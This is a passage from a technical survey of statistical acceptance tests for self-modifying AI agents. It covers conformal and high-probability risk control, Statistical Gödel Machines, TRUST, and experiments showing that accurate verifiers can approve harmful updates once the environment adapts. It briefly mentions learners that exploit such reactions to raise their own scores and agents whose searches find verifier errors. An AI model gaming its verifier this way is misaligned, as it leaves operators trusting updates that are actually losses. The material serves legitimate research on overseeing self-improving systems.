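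Repetition also weakens the guarantee. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper's error bound for $k$ rounds to $\min\{1, k\delta\}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer limits the chance of error. An operator who wants a 5% limit over 20 rounds has to test each round at 0.25%, which requires still more data.

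### Conformal policy control

A rejected candidate may be harmless in most of what it does. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore blend the candidate with a policy that is already known to be safe enough. The user names the highest acceptable risk $\alpha$, which is the average of some loss between 0 and $B$, such as whether an action breaks a rule. Given a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a candidate $\pi_C$, the blended policy is

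$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_C(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ caps the agent's probability of taking each action at $\beta$ times the safe policy's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the safe policy picks each of two actions half the time and the candidate picks the first 90% of the time, $\beta = 0.2$ gives the safe policy, $\beta = 0.5$ gives a policy that picks the first action 71% of the time, and $\beta = 1.8$ gives the candidate.

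The method tries values of $\beta$ in order, starting with the most cautious. For each, it reweights the losses in the old records and adds an allowance for the next action, assuming that action will have the worst possible loss. It stops before this estimate exceeds $\alpha$. To act, the agent draws a proposal and accepts or rejects it at random so that the accepted actions follow the blended policy.

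Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon^{(1)},$$

where $\epsilon^{(1)}$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one data point is replaced. The theorem holds for any finite sample and any way of training the candidate. It requires a safe policy with risk at most $\alpha$, overlap between the policies, and exact weights. The weights have to correct for feedback covariate shift, and exact ones are again impractical to calculate. The practical version approximates the earlier policies by a single mixture, which the theorem doesn't cover.

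In one experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. The share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit with control, while the best sequences continued to improve. Moderate limits, above 60%, led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a second experiment, the method chose training data for prediction models, keeping violations near the target of 20% while reducing prediction error on three data sets.

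The guarantee covers only risk, so a blended policy may pass and still be less useful than the incumbent. It also assumes the context $x$ comes from a fixed distribution, but in a task with many steps, the context depends on the agent's earlier actions. An operator could treat an entire run as one action, but the weights would again be long products. The agent would also have to finish a run before rejecting it, which is acceptable in a sandbox but too late on a live system.

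### Control with high probability

An average can hide bad cases. If calibration data lead to a policy with 2% risk nine times out of ten and to one with 32% risk otherwise, the expected risk is 5%, but an operator who deploys only one policy has a one-in-ten chance of getting the policy with 32% risk.

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the probability of exceeding the risk limit below a chosen $\delta$. For each updated policy, they take a finite set of versions and estimate each version's risk from earlier data. The version that looks best may be one whose risk was underestimated, so they estimate how large the worst underestimate in the set is likely to be and add this margin to every estimate. The agent may use only versions whose estimated risk, with the margin added, stays within the limit. If there are none,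 it uses a known safe policy.

They also replace the simple mixture approximation of the weights with one that uses all the data and rounds together. The new approximation starts from a table of how likely each policy was to produce each data point, then rescales the rows and columns until each one adds up to 1.

The guarantee is weaker than that of conformal policy control in that it holds only in the limit of many rounds. It also assumes that every policy gives every action some minimum probability, that the policies stabilize over time, and that contexts are independent draws from one distribution. A self-modifying agent may violate the stability assumption whenever it rewrites itself substantially, and a guarantee in the limit provides little assurance about its first few updates.

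Guo and colleagues tested the method on a breast-cancer diagnosis task that started with 50 records and added 20 per round. The risk was the share of cancers missed, with a limit of 4% and $\delta = 0.1$. Over 500 repetitions, their method met the limit as often as required, while earlier methods designed to limit only average risk needed more data before they met it. Their method also reached its targets on a stock-selection task and on safety questions for a language model.

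Only the diagnosis and stock tasks included the feedback that matters for self-modification, where results influence the next update. In the language-model task, the sequence of models was fixed in advance, and a further test on medical answers had no updates. The experiments therefore support the method for small, one-step decision problems, but do not show how it would work for a language-model agent that learns from its own results.

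### Rules that the candidate may change

The sequence weights handle new states correctly when there is enough overlap, but only because the environment's factors cancel. If people or systems respond differently once the candidate is in use, the correct weight is

$$w(\tau)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{P_C(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{P_I(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)},$$

where $P_I$ and $P_C$ are the responses after the deployment of each agent. The operator knows the first factor. Nobody can calculate the second from the incumbent's records, because they contain no responses to the candidate. In terms of performative reinforcement learning, off-policy evaluation estimates the candidate's value in the environment that the incumbent left behind.

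All three methods that choose or control policies depend on this assumption. Thomas and colleagues state that starting states, transitions and rewards must follow fixed rules, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because these rules drift. Prinster and colleagues note that the agent knows how its own behaviour has changed but not how the world will respond to an action, and they recommend recalibrating if the contexts begin to shift. Guo and colleagues assume in their derivation that the distribution of contexts stays the same.

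In the example of the two ways to start a task, the candidate's merge rate estimated from the incumbent's records is 77%, compared with 65% for the incumbent. Suppose that maintainers grow tired of the long test reports that now accompany nearly every patch, and merge only 60% of those patches instead of 80%. The candidate's real rate is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59, but the estimate from the old records would still be 77%, however many records there were.

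## What acceptance tests for self-modifying agents guarantee

Off-policy evaluation assumes that the world responds to the candidate as it did to the incumbent. Since 2025, researchers have published several acceptance tests designed for agents that modify themselves, and some of them allow for a change in that response. The tests share a basic form. They accept a candidate if

$$\text{measured old-task gain} \;>\; \text{margin for sampling error} + \text{allowance for self-induced shift}.$$

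The margin shrinks as the operator runs more test tasks, and the statistics behind it are well established. The tests differ mainly in the allowance. Some set it to zero, and others require the operator to find it without seeing the tasks it refers to.

### Certificates for a fixed objective

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for complex learning systems, whose performance people usually know only from noisy measurements. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate. They fix an evaluation distribution $P$ and a score $r(s,z)$ between 0 and 1 for system $s$ on test case $z$, and define the system's utility as

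$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\,[r(s,Z)].$$

One version of their test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. For each task drawn from $P$, the test multiplies the stake by $1+\lambda X$, where $X$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's and $\lambda$ is a fraction chosen beforehand. With pass-or-fail scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, a task that only the candidate solves raises the stake by half, a task that only the incumbent solves cuts it by half, and other tasks leave it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent on average, the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the test accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight tasks in this example.

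The method lowers $\alpha$ from one test to the next so that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better stays below a chosen $\delta$, however many rounds there are. If $U$ also stays the same throughout, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every accepted change raises $U$. In a simulation with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, a rule that accepted any candidate that scored higher on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. For the schedule Wu and colleagues used, the theorem limits the probability of this happening in a run to 5%.

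*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a less strict method, TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the incumbent by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ or more. Updates that lose less than $\varepsilon$ count as acceptable, so an agent could lose several points over a series of small steps without violating the guarantee. TRUST draws its test tasks from a fixed pool and requires stronger evidence when it reuses them, since later candidates may have adapted to earlier results. This correction for overfitting works only if the operator sets it at least as large as the real bias.

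The guarantee refers to a single collection of tasks. Gao and colleagues begin with "Let $\mathcal{D}$ denote the distribution of tasks" and define the score of an agent $\theta$ as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\,\Omega}\,\big[u(X, S_\theta(X,\Omega))\big],$$

where $S_\theta(X,\Omega)$ is the agent's output on task $X$, $\Omega$ is the randomness in its run and $u$ is the score of that output. The agent $\theta$ affects the output, but $\mathcal{D}$ is the same for every agent. The same is true of $P$ in the definition of $U$. Neither method includes an allowance for self-induced shift, so candidate B from the example of easy and hard tasks could earn a correct certificate from either. Its gain of 0.02 on the old mix is real. A formula from Wu and colleagues for a simpler test with a fixed sample size shows that about 53,000 paired tasks are enough for a 90% chance of accepting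 such a gain at $\alpha = 0.05$. All of those tasks would come from the old mix.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, each with two language models. Under a rule that accepts any higher score, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The experiments support the statistical method but did not test it under self-induced shift, because the benchmark questions are the same whichever agent answers them.

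An operator could draw new test tasks from current work before each round. Each certificate would then apply to the distribution that the current incumbent induces. The limit on false acceptances in the Statistical Gödel Machine would still hold, because its proof requires only a valid test in each round. But the guarantee of steady improvement would no longer hold, because it requires $U$ to stay the same across rounds. For example, certificates could correctly approve every replacement in the earlier cycle between B and the old incumbent.

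The certificate also applies to only one object. Wu and colleagues distinguish between a frozen model, whose score varies with the sampled test cases, and a training procedure, whose score varies from one training run to the next. A certificate for a trained model does not cover the procedure that trained it. They add that the premises need to be reconsidered if the score, the evaluation distribution or the system's state changes outside the certified step. For example, a coding agent that keeps adding to its memory file after adoption gradually becomes a different system from the one that passed, even if its users behave as before.

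### A test that separates failures from successes

Cai and colleagues also begin with a fixed distribution of user tasks, but divide the candidate's gain into two parts. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the part of the average gain that comes from tasks it fails, and $D_R$ the average size of the change in expected score on tasks it solves. Since a change on solved tasks might be a loss,

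$$\text{old-task gain} \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)\,D_R.$$

The operator sets a minimum for $L$ and a maximum for $D_R$. The test accepts a candidate if its estimates meet both limits and the limits guarantee a positive gain after margins for sampling error. Suppose the incumbent solves 78% of tasks and the operator allows an average change of 0.05 on solved tasks. Even with perfect measurements, the candidate must gain more than 0.78 × 0.05 = 0.039 on failed tasks.

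This is demanding even when the tasks don't shift. In an experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications to a harness in three ways. They tested each modification on 48 tasks and later checked it on separate ones. On the separate tasks, about a third of the modifications appeared to meet a preset target for $L$ and $D_R$, but the original test had accepted only two. Further runs confirmed that one rejected modification had raised the average score on the checking tasks by at least 0.055. The original test used too little data to detect the improvement. Any allowance for shift would lead to more rejections.

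### Tasks that depend on the agent

In an appendix, Cai and colleagues drop the assumption that all agents face the same tasks. In their agent-response model, agent $A$ at step $k$ has its own task distribution $D_{A,k}$, which arises once users have settled into working with that agent. This distribution depends on the agent and on outside conditions but not on earlier agents, so the model has no memory, like the basic distribution map in performative prediction. It would not fit users who lost trust in an agent after one bad version and stayed away when a better one arrived.

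Let $\eta_k$ be the total variation distance that the task distribution moves between steps $k$ and $k+1$, which also limits how far the move can lower an agent's average score. Over many steps, with high probability, the total improvement is at least

$$\sum_{\text{adopted steps}} \Delta_k \;-\; \sum_{\text{all steps}} \eta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gain that the test guaranteed at step $k$. The drift counts even at steps where the operator rejects the candidate.

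One full cycle between B and the old incumbent has gains of 0.02 and 0.04 and two shifts of 0.4 each. The formula allows a loss of up to 0.74, but the actual change is zero. The bound is very loose, but it correctly doesn't guarantee progress from the two successful tests.

### The inequality for one update

Test tasks may also differ from the work that the current agent already receives, for instance because they come from last year's logs or a public benchmark. Cai and colleagues handle this mismatch separately from the drift between steps. Write $J_{eval}(A)$ for agent $A$'s average score on the evaluation tasks at step $k$, $J_{now}(A)$ for its average on the deployed work at step $k$, and $J_{next}(A)$ for its average on the deployed work at step $k+1$. If the operator replaces incumbent $I$ with candidate $C$, the change in the deployed score is

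$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{next}(C) - J_{now}(I) ={}& \underbrace{J_{eval}(C) - J_{eval}(I)}_{\text{gain on the evaluation tasks}} + \underbrace{J_{next}(C) - J_{now}(C)}_{\text{drift after the update}} \\
&+ \underbrace{J_{now}(C) - J_{eval}(C)}_{\text{mismatch for the candidate}} + \underbrace{J_{eval}(I) - J_{now}(I)}_{\text{mismatch for the incumbent}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand side adds and subtracts the same quantities, so the equation always holds. The next step is to find the worst possible value of each bracket:

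- **Gain.** When the test accepts a candidate and is right, the gain is at least the guaranteed $\Delta$. With probability at most $\beta$ the test accepts a candidate that falls short, and the gain could then be as low as −1. Since $\Delta$ is at most 1, these errors reduce the average by at most $2\beta$.
- **Drift.** This bracket compares the candidate's scores on two distributions of deployed work. It is at least $-\eta_{step}$, where $\eta_{step}$ is a bound on the total variation distance between them.
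- **Mismatch.** Let $\eta_{obs}$ be the largest difference between $J_{now}(A)$ and $J_{eval}(A)$ for any agent $A$ that might be in use before or after the update. Each mismatch bracket is then at least $-\eta_{obs}$.

Averaging over the possible outcomes of the test gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{change in deployed score}] \;\ge\; \chi - 2\beta - \mathbb{E}[\eta_{step}] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_{obs}],$$

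where $\chi$ is the average guaranteed gain, counted as zero when the operator keeps the incumbent.

If outside conditions stay the same, the left-hand side is the average change from before the update to after it. An updated agent can therefore fail this test and still be better at the new work, as candidate A was.

The error probability term, $2\beta$, is also large here. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is 0.10, more than candidate A's whole old-task gain of 0.08.

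### How much data the mismatch term needs

The mismatch concerns work that already exists, so an operator can estimate it. Cai and colleagues propose sorting tasks into $m$ categories fixed in advance and comparing how often each occurs in samples from the two sources. With $n$ tasks from each source, the measured total variation distance between the category frequencies has an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\beta_{obs})}{n}}$$

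with probability at least $1-\beta_{obs}$. The $\sqrt{m/n}$ term bounds the average error in the estimated frequencies, and the other term allows for an unlucky sample.

With 20 categories, 2,000 tasks from each source and 95% confidence, the error is 0.100 + 0.061, or about 0.16. The inequality deducts the mismatch twice, so the candidate needs a guaranteed gain of about 0.32 even if the operator sees no mismatch at all. The deduction shrinks slowly as the samples grow:

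| Tasks from each source | Sampling error | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.161 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.14 |
| 83,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 517,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

Candidate A's gain of 0.08 would offset the deduction at about 32,000 tasks per source, and B's gain of 0.02 would do so at about 517,000. These figures leave out the other terms of the inequality and assume a measured distance of zero, which is very unlikely. If 20 categories are equally common in both sources, two samples of 2,000 tasks will typically show a distance of about 0.055 by chance. Adding the sampling error to that distance and doubling the total raises the deduction to about 0.43.

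Some of this effort is avoidable. The operator only has to record each task's category, without running an agent on it, so a busy service might collect 83,000 tasks quickly. If the mix of categories in the evaluation set is known, the operator needs to sample only the deployed work, which roughly halves the error. The formula is also conservative. With just two categories and 20% hard tasks in both sources, it gives an error of 0.09 for samples of 2,000, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two shares of hard tasks would be about ±0.025.

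The double deduction can also be too large when the agents are similar. Together, the two mismatch brackets equal the change in the candidate's advantage over the incumbent between the evaluation tasks and the deployed ones. As in the sharper bound for covariate shift, this change is at most the total variation distance times the range of that advantage across tasks. For candidate B the range is 0.15, so at a distance of 0.16 the deduction would be only 0.024 instead of 0.32. But the operator would need to know both agents' scores in every category. With 100 test tasks in each of 20 categories, the standard error of each estimated advantage could be about 0.07, and the estimated range would be wide even for a harmless edit.

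The other condition is that tasks within a category must be alike, and more data cannot remove it. Cai and colleagues show that the frequencies control the mismatch only up to an extra term $\zeta$, the largest difference in any agent's expected score between two tasks in the same category. If an agent solves some "database bugs" 90% of the time and others 40% of the time, $\zeta$ is at least 0.5. The inequality deducts $\zeta$ twice, so it would subtract at least 1 and no gain could pass. Finer categories reduce $\zeta$ but require more data because they increase $m$.

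### The drift after the update

Even a perfect estimate of the mismatch covers only the tasks that the incumbent receives now. The drift term also depends on tasks that will arrive after the update, so it requires an advance bound on users' response. Cai and colleagues suggest adding this bound to the required margin. In their test, a bound of $b$ raises the minimum gain on failed tasks by $b$.

In the example of an incumbent that solves 78% of tasks, the candidate had to gain 0.039 on failed tasks. With $b = 0.10$, it would have to gain 0.139. A candidate can gain at most 0.22, by solving every task the incumbent fails. Gaining 0.139 would therefore mean solving almost two-thirds of those tasks, and a bound of 0.19 would rule out every update.

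The operator might use the tasks that arrive after each modification is adopted to set a bound on how much future updates will change the incoming tasks. But a new tool could attract different work than a prompt edit would, so the next update could change the tasks more than earlier ones did.

### An allowance computed from rewards

Sengupta proposes an acceptance test that calculates its allowance from the test results. The system has a frozen language model and an editable harness. To judge a harness edit, the test runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same batch of tasks, with matched random seeds and separate working copies. It then computes

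$$\text{lower confidence limit of the average of } (R_C - R_I) \;-\; \varepsilon\,W_1(R_C, R_I),$$

where $R_C$ and $R_I$ are the two agents' rewards, $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity and $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance between the two samples of rewards. The candidate passes unless the result is below a small negative tolerance.

The formula resembles the allowance in performative prediction, but it uses a distance between rewards because harness edits have no distance between parameters. The two agents run the same tasks, so the reward distance measures how differently they score on those tasks and cannot measure a change in which tasks arrive.

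With pass-or-fail rewards, the distance is the difference between the two success rates, so a positive gain $g$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)g$, leaving aside sampling error and the tolerance. Every improvement on the old tasks still passes if the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is below 1, but none passes if it is above 1, and larger improvements then fail by more. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, candidate B's gain falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the test still accepts B although it loses 0.04 on the tasks that follow. The test cannot accept candidate A and reject B at any value of $\varepsilon$.

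Sengupta's rewards can also take values between 0 and 1, so the distance can be larger than the difference in averages. But the distance doesn't depend on which reward belongs to which task. If the incumbent solves only the first half of the test tasks and the candidate only the second half, their rewards have the same distribution and the distance is zero. If the tasks then shifted towards the first half, the candidate would do much worse than the incumbent.

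The allowance would make sense if the task mix moved by at most a known constant times the change in the distribution of rewards. This might be roughly true if users respond only to how often the agent succeeds. It fails if they respond to something the reward leaves out, such as the agent's speed or the length of its reports. In the earlier example, B's success rate rose by 0.02 while the task mix moved by 0.4, so the constant would have to be at least 20. With pass-or-fail rewards, the test would then reject every improvement.

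As a further precaution, the test widens the margin if the incumbent's rewards have shown a trend over earlier rounds. This adjustment responds to drift that has already happened. Sengupta calls it a conservative heuristic because the method behind it was developed for changes that the agent does not cause.

The test's statistical components come from published results, but Sengupta calls their combination "an empirical construct we do not prove safe". The correction also relies on a known bound for $\varepsilon$. Sengupta left the test out of the live software-repair runs because it took too long, so those runs provide no evidence about it. In them, the rest of the system raised the number of issues solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another.

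A test may still work without a proof because, as Sengupta notes, breaking a theorem's assumption removes the guarantee without making the conclusion false. Depending on the problem, the theorem's bound may still hold, weaken gradually or fail. Sengupta cites the retraining theorem from performative prediction as a case in which learning can still converge.

### Transfer to deployment as a premise

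In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) makes the connection between test and deployment an explicit premise. Most of the paper is about whether an update lets an agent solve new tasks or only find known solutions faster. Proposition E.3 gives a separate set of sufficient conditions for choosing between an incumbent and a successor.

Before each test, the operator fixes the two agents, the criterion for comparing them, the number of test tasks $m$, the required gain $\tau$ and an allowance $b$. The test then collects $m$ independent differences between the two agents' scores, $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$, all with the same mean $\mu$. Let $G$ be the candidate's true gain in deployment. The premise that links the two is

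$$G \ge \mu - b.$$

This has to hold for every history that could lead to the test, including those in which earlier results shaped the candidate.

A threshold follows from these conditions by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The average of the $Y$ values exceeds $\mu$ by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/m}$ with probability at most $\delta$. An operator can therefore accept the candidate if

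$$\bar{Y} > \tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

If the true gain $G$ is below $\tau$, then $\mu$ is below $\tau + b$ by the premise, and the candidate passes with probability at most $\delta$. For $\tau = 0$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 paired tasks, the sampling margin is 0.055. With an allowance of 0.10, the measured gain would have to exceed 0.155. It would still have to exceed 0.10 no matter how many tasks the operator added.

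Lu requires an independent justification for the allowance, because the sample cannot provide one. Every $Y$ comes from the evaluation process, and its distribution is the same whether users ignore the update or respond by sending completely different work. A larger sample gives a better estimate of $\mu$ but no information about the gap between $\mu$ and $G$. Wang and colleagues study a similar gap experimentally, under the name "Improvement Fidelity".

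The size of the allowance also depends on what the operator means by a gain in deployment. Lu requires a fixed criterion but does not dictate which one. For the two candidates in the example of easy and hard tasks, the smallest valid allowances are:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain on the old tasks ($\mu$) | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| New-task gain | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Allowance if $G$ is the new-task gain | 0 | 0.06 |
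| Before-and-after change | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| Allowance if $G$ is the before-and-after change | 0.18 | 0.30 |

An operator who cared about the new-task gain and used an allowance of 0.06 for both candidates would reject candidate B. Candidate A could pass, but its gain exceeds the allowance by only 0.02, so the sampling margin would have to be below 0.02, which requires about 15,000 paired tasks. If the operator instead judged candidates by the before-and-after change, both would fail under the correct allowances.

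An allowance can be justified by limiting the possible shift directly. Suppose a company sends hard tasks elsewhere whenever they would exceed 30% of the agent's work. The share of hard tasks can then rise by at most 0.10 from the original 20%. Since B's advantage over the incumbent differs by 0.15 between easy and hard tasks, an allowance of 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 is enough for the new-task gain, as long as the scores within each category stay the same and the share of hard tasks doesn't fall below 10%. B's old-task gain of 0.02 exceeds this allowance by 0.005. B is therefore still slightly better than the incumbent at 30% hard tasks, but confirming that with this test would take about 240,000 paired tasks.

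## Experiments in which the environment responds to the update

An operator has to set the allowance for users' reactions before anyone can observe them. In a simulation, researchers can deploy both agents, let the simulated world react to each, and compare the outcome with the test's prediction. Wang and colleagues did this with poker, driving and other games. In earlier experiments, Krueger and colleagues looked for learning algorithms that exploit such reactions to raise their own scores.

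### Improvement Fidelity

Wang and colleagues assume that a cheap verifier gives each policy $\pi$ a score $J_V(\pi)$. Let $M(\pi)$ be the environment that results from deploying $\pi$, as in performative reinforcement learning, and let $J(\pi, M)$ be the score that $\pi$ really earns in environment $M$. An update from incumbent $\pi_I$ to candidate $\pi_C$ then has a predicted and an actual improvement:

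$$\Delta_V = J_V(\pi_C) - J_V(\pi_I), \qquad \Delta_* = J(\pi_C, M(\pi_C)) - J(\pi_I, M(\pi_I)).$$

Improvement Fidelity is the extent to which $\Delta_V$ agrees with $\Delta_*$ in sign and order over the updates the agent proposes. A reversal is an update with a positive $\Delta_V$ and a negative $\Delta_*$.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of improvement, which are direct, actor and strategic. Direct improvement is the old-task gain, $J(\pi_C, M(\pi_I)) - J(\pi_I, M(\pi_I))$. Actor and strategic improvement are both changes in performance from before the update to after it, but other agents can adapt only at the strategic level.

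The before-and-after change is a suitable measure in these simulations because both agents start from the same initial state and face the same starting opponents, so keeping the incumbent also keeps its environment.

### An accurate verifier that is wrong about every update

A verifier can rank policies almost perfectly and still misjudge every update an agent proposes. To prove this, Wang and colleagues take $n$ policies whose true scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The verifier scores every policy correctly except two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its mean error is $2/[n(n-1)]$, and its rank correlation with the truth is $1 - 12/[n(n^2-1)]$. With 100 policies, the mean error is 0.0002 and the correlation is 0.99999. But if the agent only proposes replacing the better of these two policies with the worse one, the verifier approves a harmful update every time.

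Each mistake in this example causes a loss of only about 0.01. If a verifier's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every policy, its predicted improvement is within $2\varepsilon$ of the actual one. A small average error does not guarantee this. A verifier that overrates one policy in a thousand by 0.5 has a mean error of 0.0005, and an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find that policy.

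The proof doesn't require the environment to respond at all. It requires only that the proposed updates differ from the policies on which someone checked the verifier. Wang and colleagues bound the effect of such a difference. The average error can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\text{variance of the error} \times \chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the mean squared importance weight between the two sets of updates, minus one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mean squared weight is 1.64, the average error can rise by at most 0.08.

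In a test on unfamiliar cases, a verifier trained on updates instead of whole policies predicted the correct sign 26 percentage points less often than a general model.

### When an error changes the choice

An agent often has several candidates and can also keep the incumbent, for a change of zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the verifier's largest error on any of these options, and let $m$ be the true lead of the best option over the next best. At worst, the verifier underrates the best option by $\varepsilon$ and overrates a rival by $\varepsilon$. It therefore makes the right choice whenever

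$$m > 2\varepsilon.$$

If this condition fails, the choice may be wrong, but its regret (the best option's actual improvement minus the chosen option's) is at most $2\varepsilon$.

In the example of easy and hard tasks, the old-task test predicts gains of 0.08 for candidate A and 0.02 for B, but their average scores actually fall by 0.10 and 0.28. Keeping the incumbent is therefore the best option by 0.10. The largest prediction error is 0.30, so the condition fails badly, and an operator who trusts the test chooses A, with a regret of 0.10. Choosing A is a mistake only if going back to the incumbent would also bring back the old mix of tasks.

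### How often apparent improvements were losses

Wang and colleagues set up 90 decisions, each with an incumbent and a fixed set of candidates. They took 30 each from Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two very small versions of poker, and 30 from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. The Melting Pot decisions used a repeated stag hunt, in which players do best by cooperating but lose out if their partner doesn't. In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the options the verifier rated highest was actually among the best.

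In a separate set of 30 decisions in Leduc poker, more of the updates that the verifier favoured turned out to be losses when there was more time for adaptation. The share was 2.5% after one step of adaptation and 51.7% after eight. A trial that ended after the first step would therefore have missed most of these losses.

If an update's gain is small, even a slight reaction from the environment can cancel it. In a controlled test with three kinds of adaptive opponent, the opponents' adaptation lowered the average improvement by only 0.024, but the reversal rate was about 95%.

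### Choosing which candidates to test in the responsive world

Letting the world respond to every candidate may cost too much. Wang and colleagues propose PIVOT-KG, a method that uses a limited number of such evaluations where they are most likely to improve the decision. It works as follows:

1. The verifier predicts an improvement for every candidate.
2. A statistical model, fitted to earlier updates with known outcomes, corrects these predictions and estimates how uncertain each one is.
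3. The method calculates how much each possible evaluation would reduce the expected regret of the final choice, divides by its cost, and runs the evaluation with the highest result.
4. It updates its estimates, including those for similar candidates, and repeats step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. It chooses the candidate with the highest expected improvement, or keeps the incumbent if none is expected to improve on it.

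Suppose the corrected improvements are 0.10 for candidate X, 0.08 for Y and −0.20 for Z, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the budget allows one exact evaluation. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, Y is the best candidate to evaluate. It has roughly a one-in-three chance of beating X, and evaluating it would raise the expected improvement of the final choice by about 0.012. Evaluating Z would raise it by less than 0.0001, even though Z is the most uncertain, because Z would have to exceed its estimate by three standard deviations to match X. Evaluating X would help about as little.

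The clearest success came in HighwayEnv, a driving simulator in which other cars react. Each decision had eight candidates, combining four driving actions with an early or late start. Wang and colleagues fitted the correction model on 40 situations and tested the method on 120 others, with four resource-intensive evaluations per decision. Average regret was 0.0435 when those four were chosen at random and 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG.

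The table compares the two methods in this and other tests. A positive difference favours PIVOT-KG.

| Test | Expensive evaluations | Regret, random choice | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, long adaptation | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker, long adaptation | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot, long adaptation | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
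| Melting Pot, short adaptation | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −0.575 (−1.042 to −0.180) |
| HighwayEnv, original test | 1 | 0.0492 | 0.0718 | −0.0226 (−0.0439 to −0.0008) |
| HighwayEnv, original test | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
| HighwayEnv, replication | 2 | 0.0254 | 0.0261 | −0.0006 (−0.0143 to 0.0145) |
| HighwayEnv, eight candidates | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

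PIVOT-KG did worse than random choice in two of these rows, and three other intervals clearly include zero, so those results are inconclusive. A test in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, was also inconclusive. PIVOT-KG's choices gained 1.89 more than random choices, with an interval from −1.29 to 5.49. The eight-candidate HighwayEnv test was a redesign that followed the two weaker tests, so its result needs replication.

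Noise is one possible explanation for the mixed results. Across the 90 poker and Melting Pot decisions, PIVOT-KG evaluated at least one of the critical candidates 97% of the time. But the noise its model assumed in each evaluation averaged about 14 times the verifier's gap between the top two candidates, so a single evaluation could not determine which of the two was better.

In the first two HighwayEnv comparisons, the methods also differed in more than their choice of evaluations. The random method kept the verifier's raw predictions for candidates it did not evaluate, while PIVOT-KG corrected them using past outcomes. Some of PIVOT-KG's advantage in this simulator may therefore come from the correction.

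That correction would be harder to learn for a self-modifying agent. The calibration and test situations in HighwayEnv used the same eight kinds of candidate, so the model could learn how well each kind usually does once other cars react. A coding agent that writes a new tool has no such record for that tool. Its operator would need outcomes from similar past edits and would have to decide which edits count as similar.

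### What a simulated response can show

In a real deployment, an operator sees only what happened after the choice that was made. A simulator can return to the starting point and run the other agent with the same random events, which removes outside drift from the comparison and makes small differences easier to detect. It could also measure the new-task gain.

Simulated responses can be useful without being realistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that realistic models of users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, but that deliberately extreme models can reveal the range of a recommender's behaviour. Likewise, the poker experiments don't need realistic responses to confirm that the environment's response alone can make a fixed verifier approve harmful updates.

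The reversal rates, however, depend on how the experimenters made the opponents adapt. Changing one aspect of that adaptation raised the rate from 2.5% to 51.7%, and neither figure estimates how often real updates fail. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares recommenders under one simulated feedback procedure, with language models standing in for the audience, and a different random seed or retraining schedule could change the speed or strength of the effect.

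The candidates in Wang and colleagues' experiments were also game and driving policies, not edits to a language-model agent's prompt or code. The results therefore don't show how developers would respond to a coding agent that starts attaching tests to its patches.

### Unit tests for learners that exploit the shift

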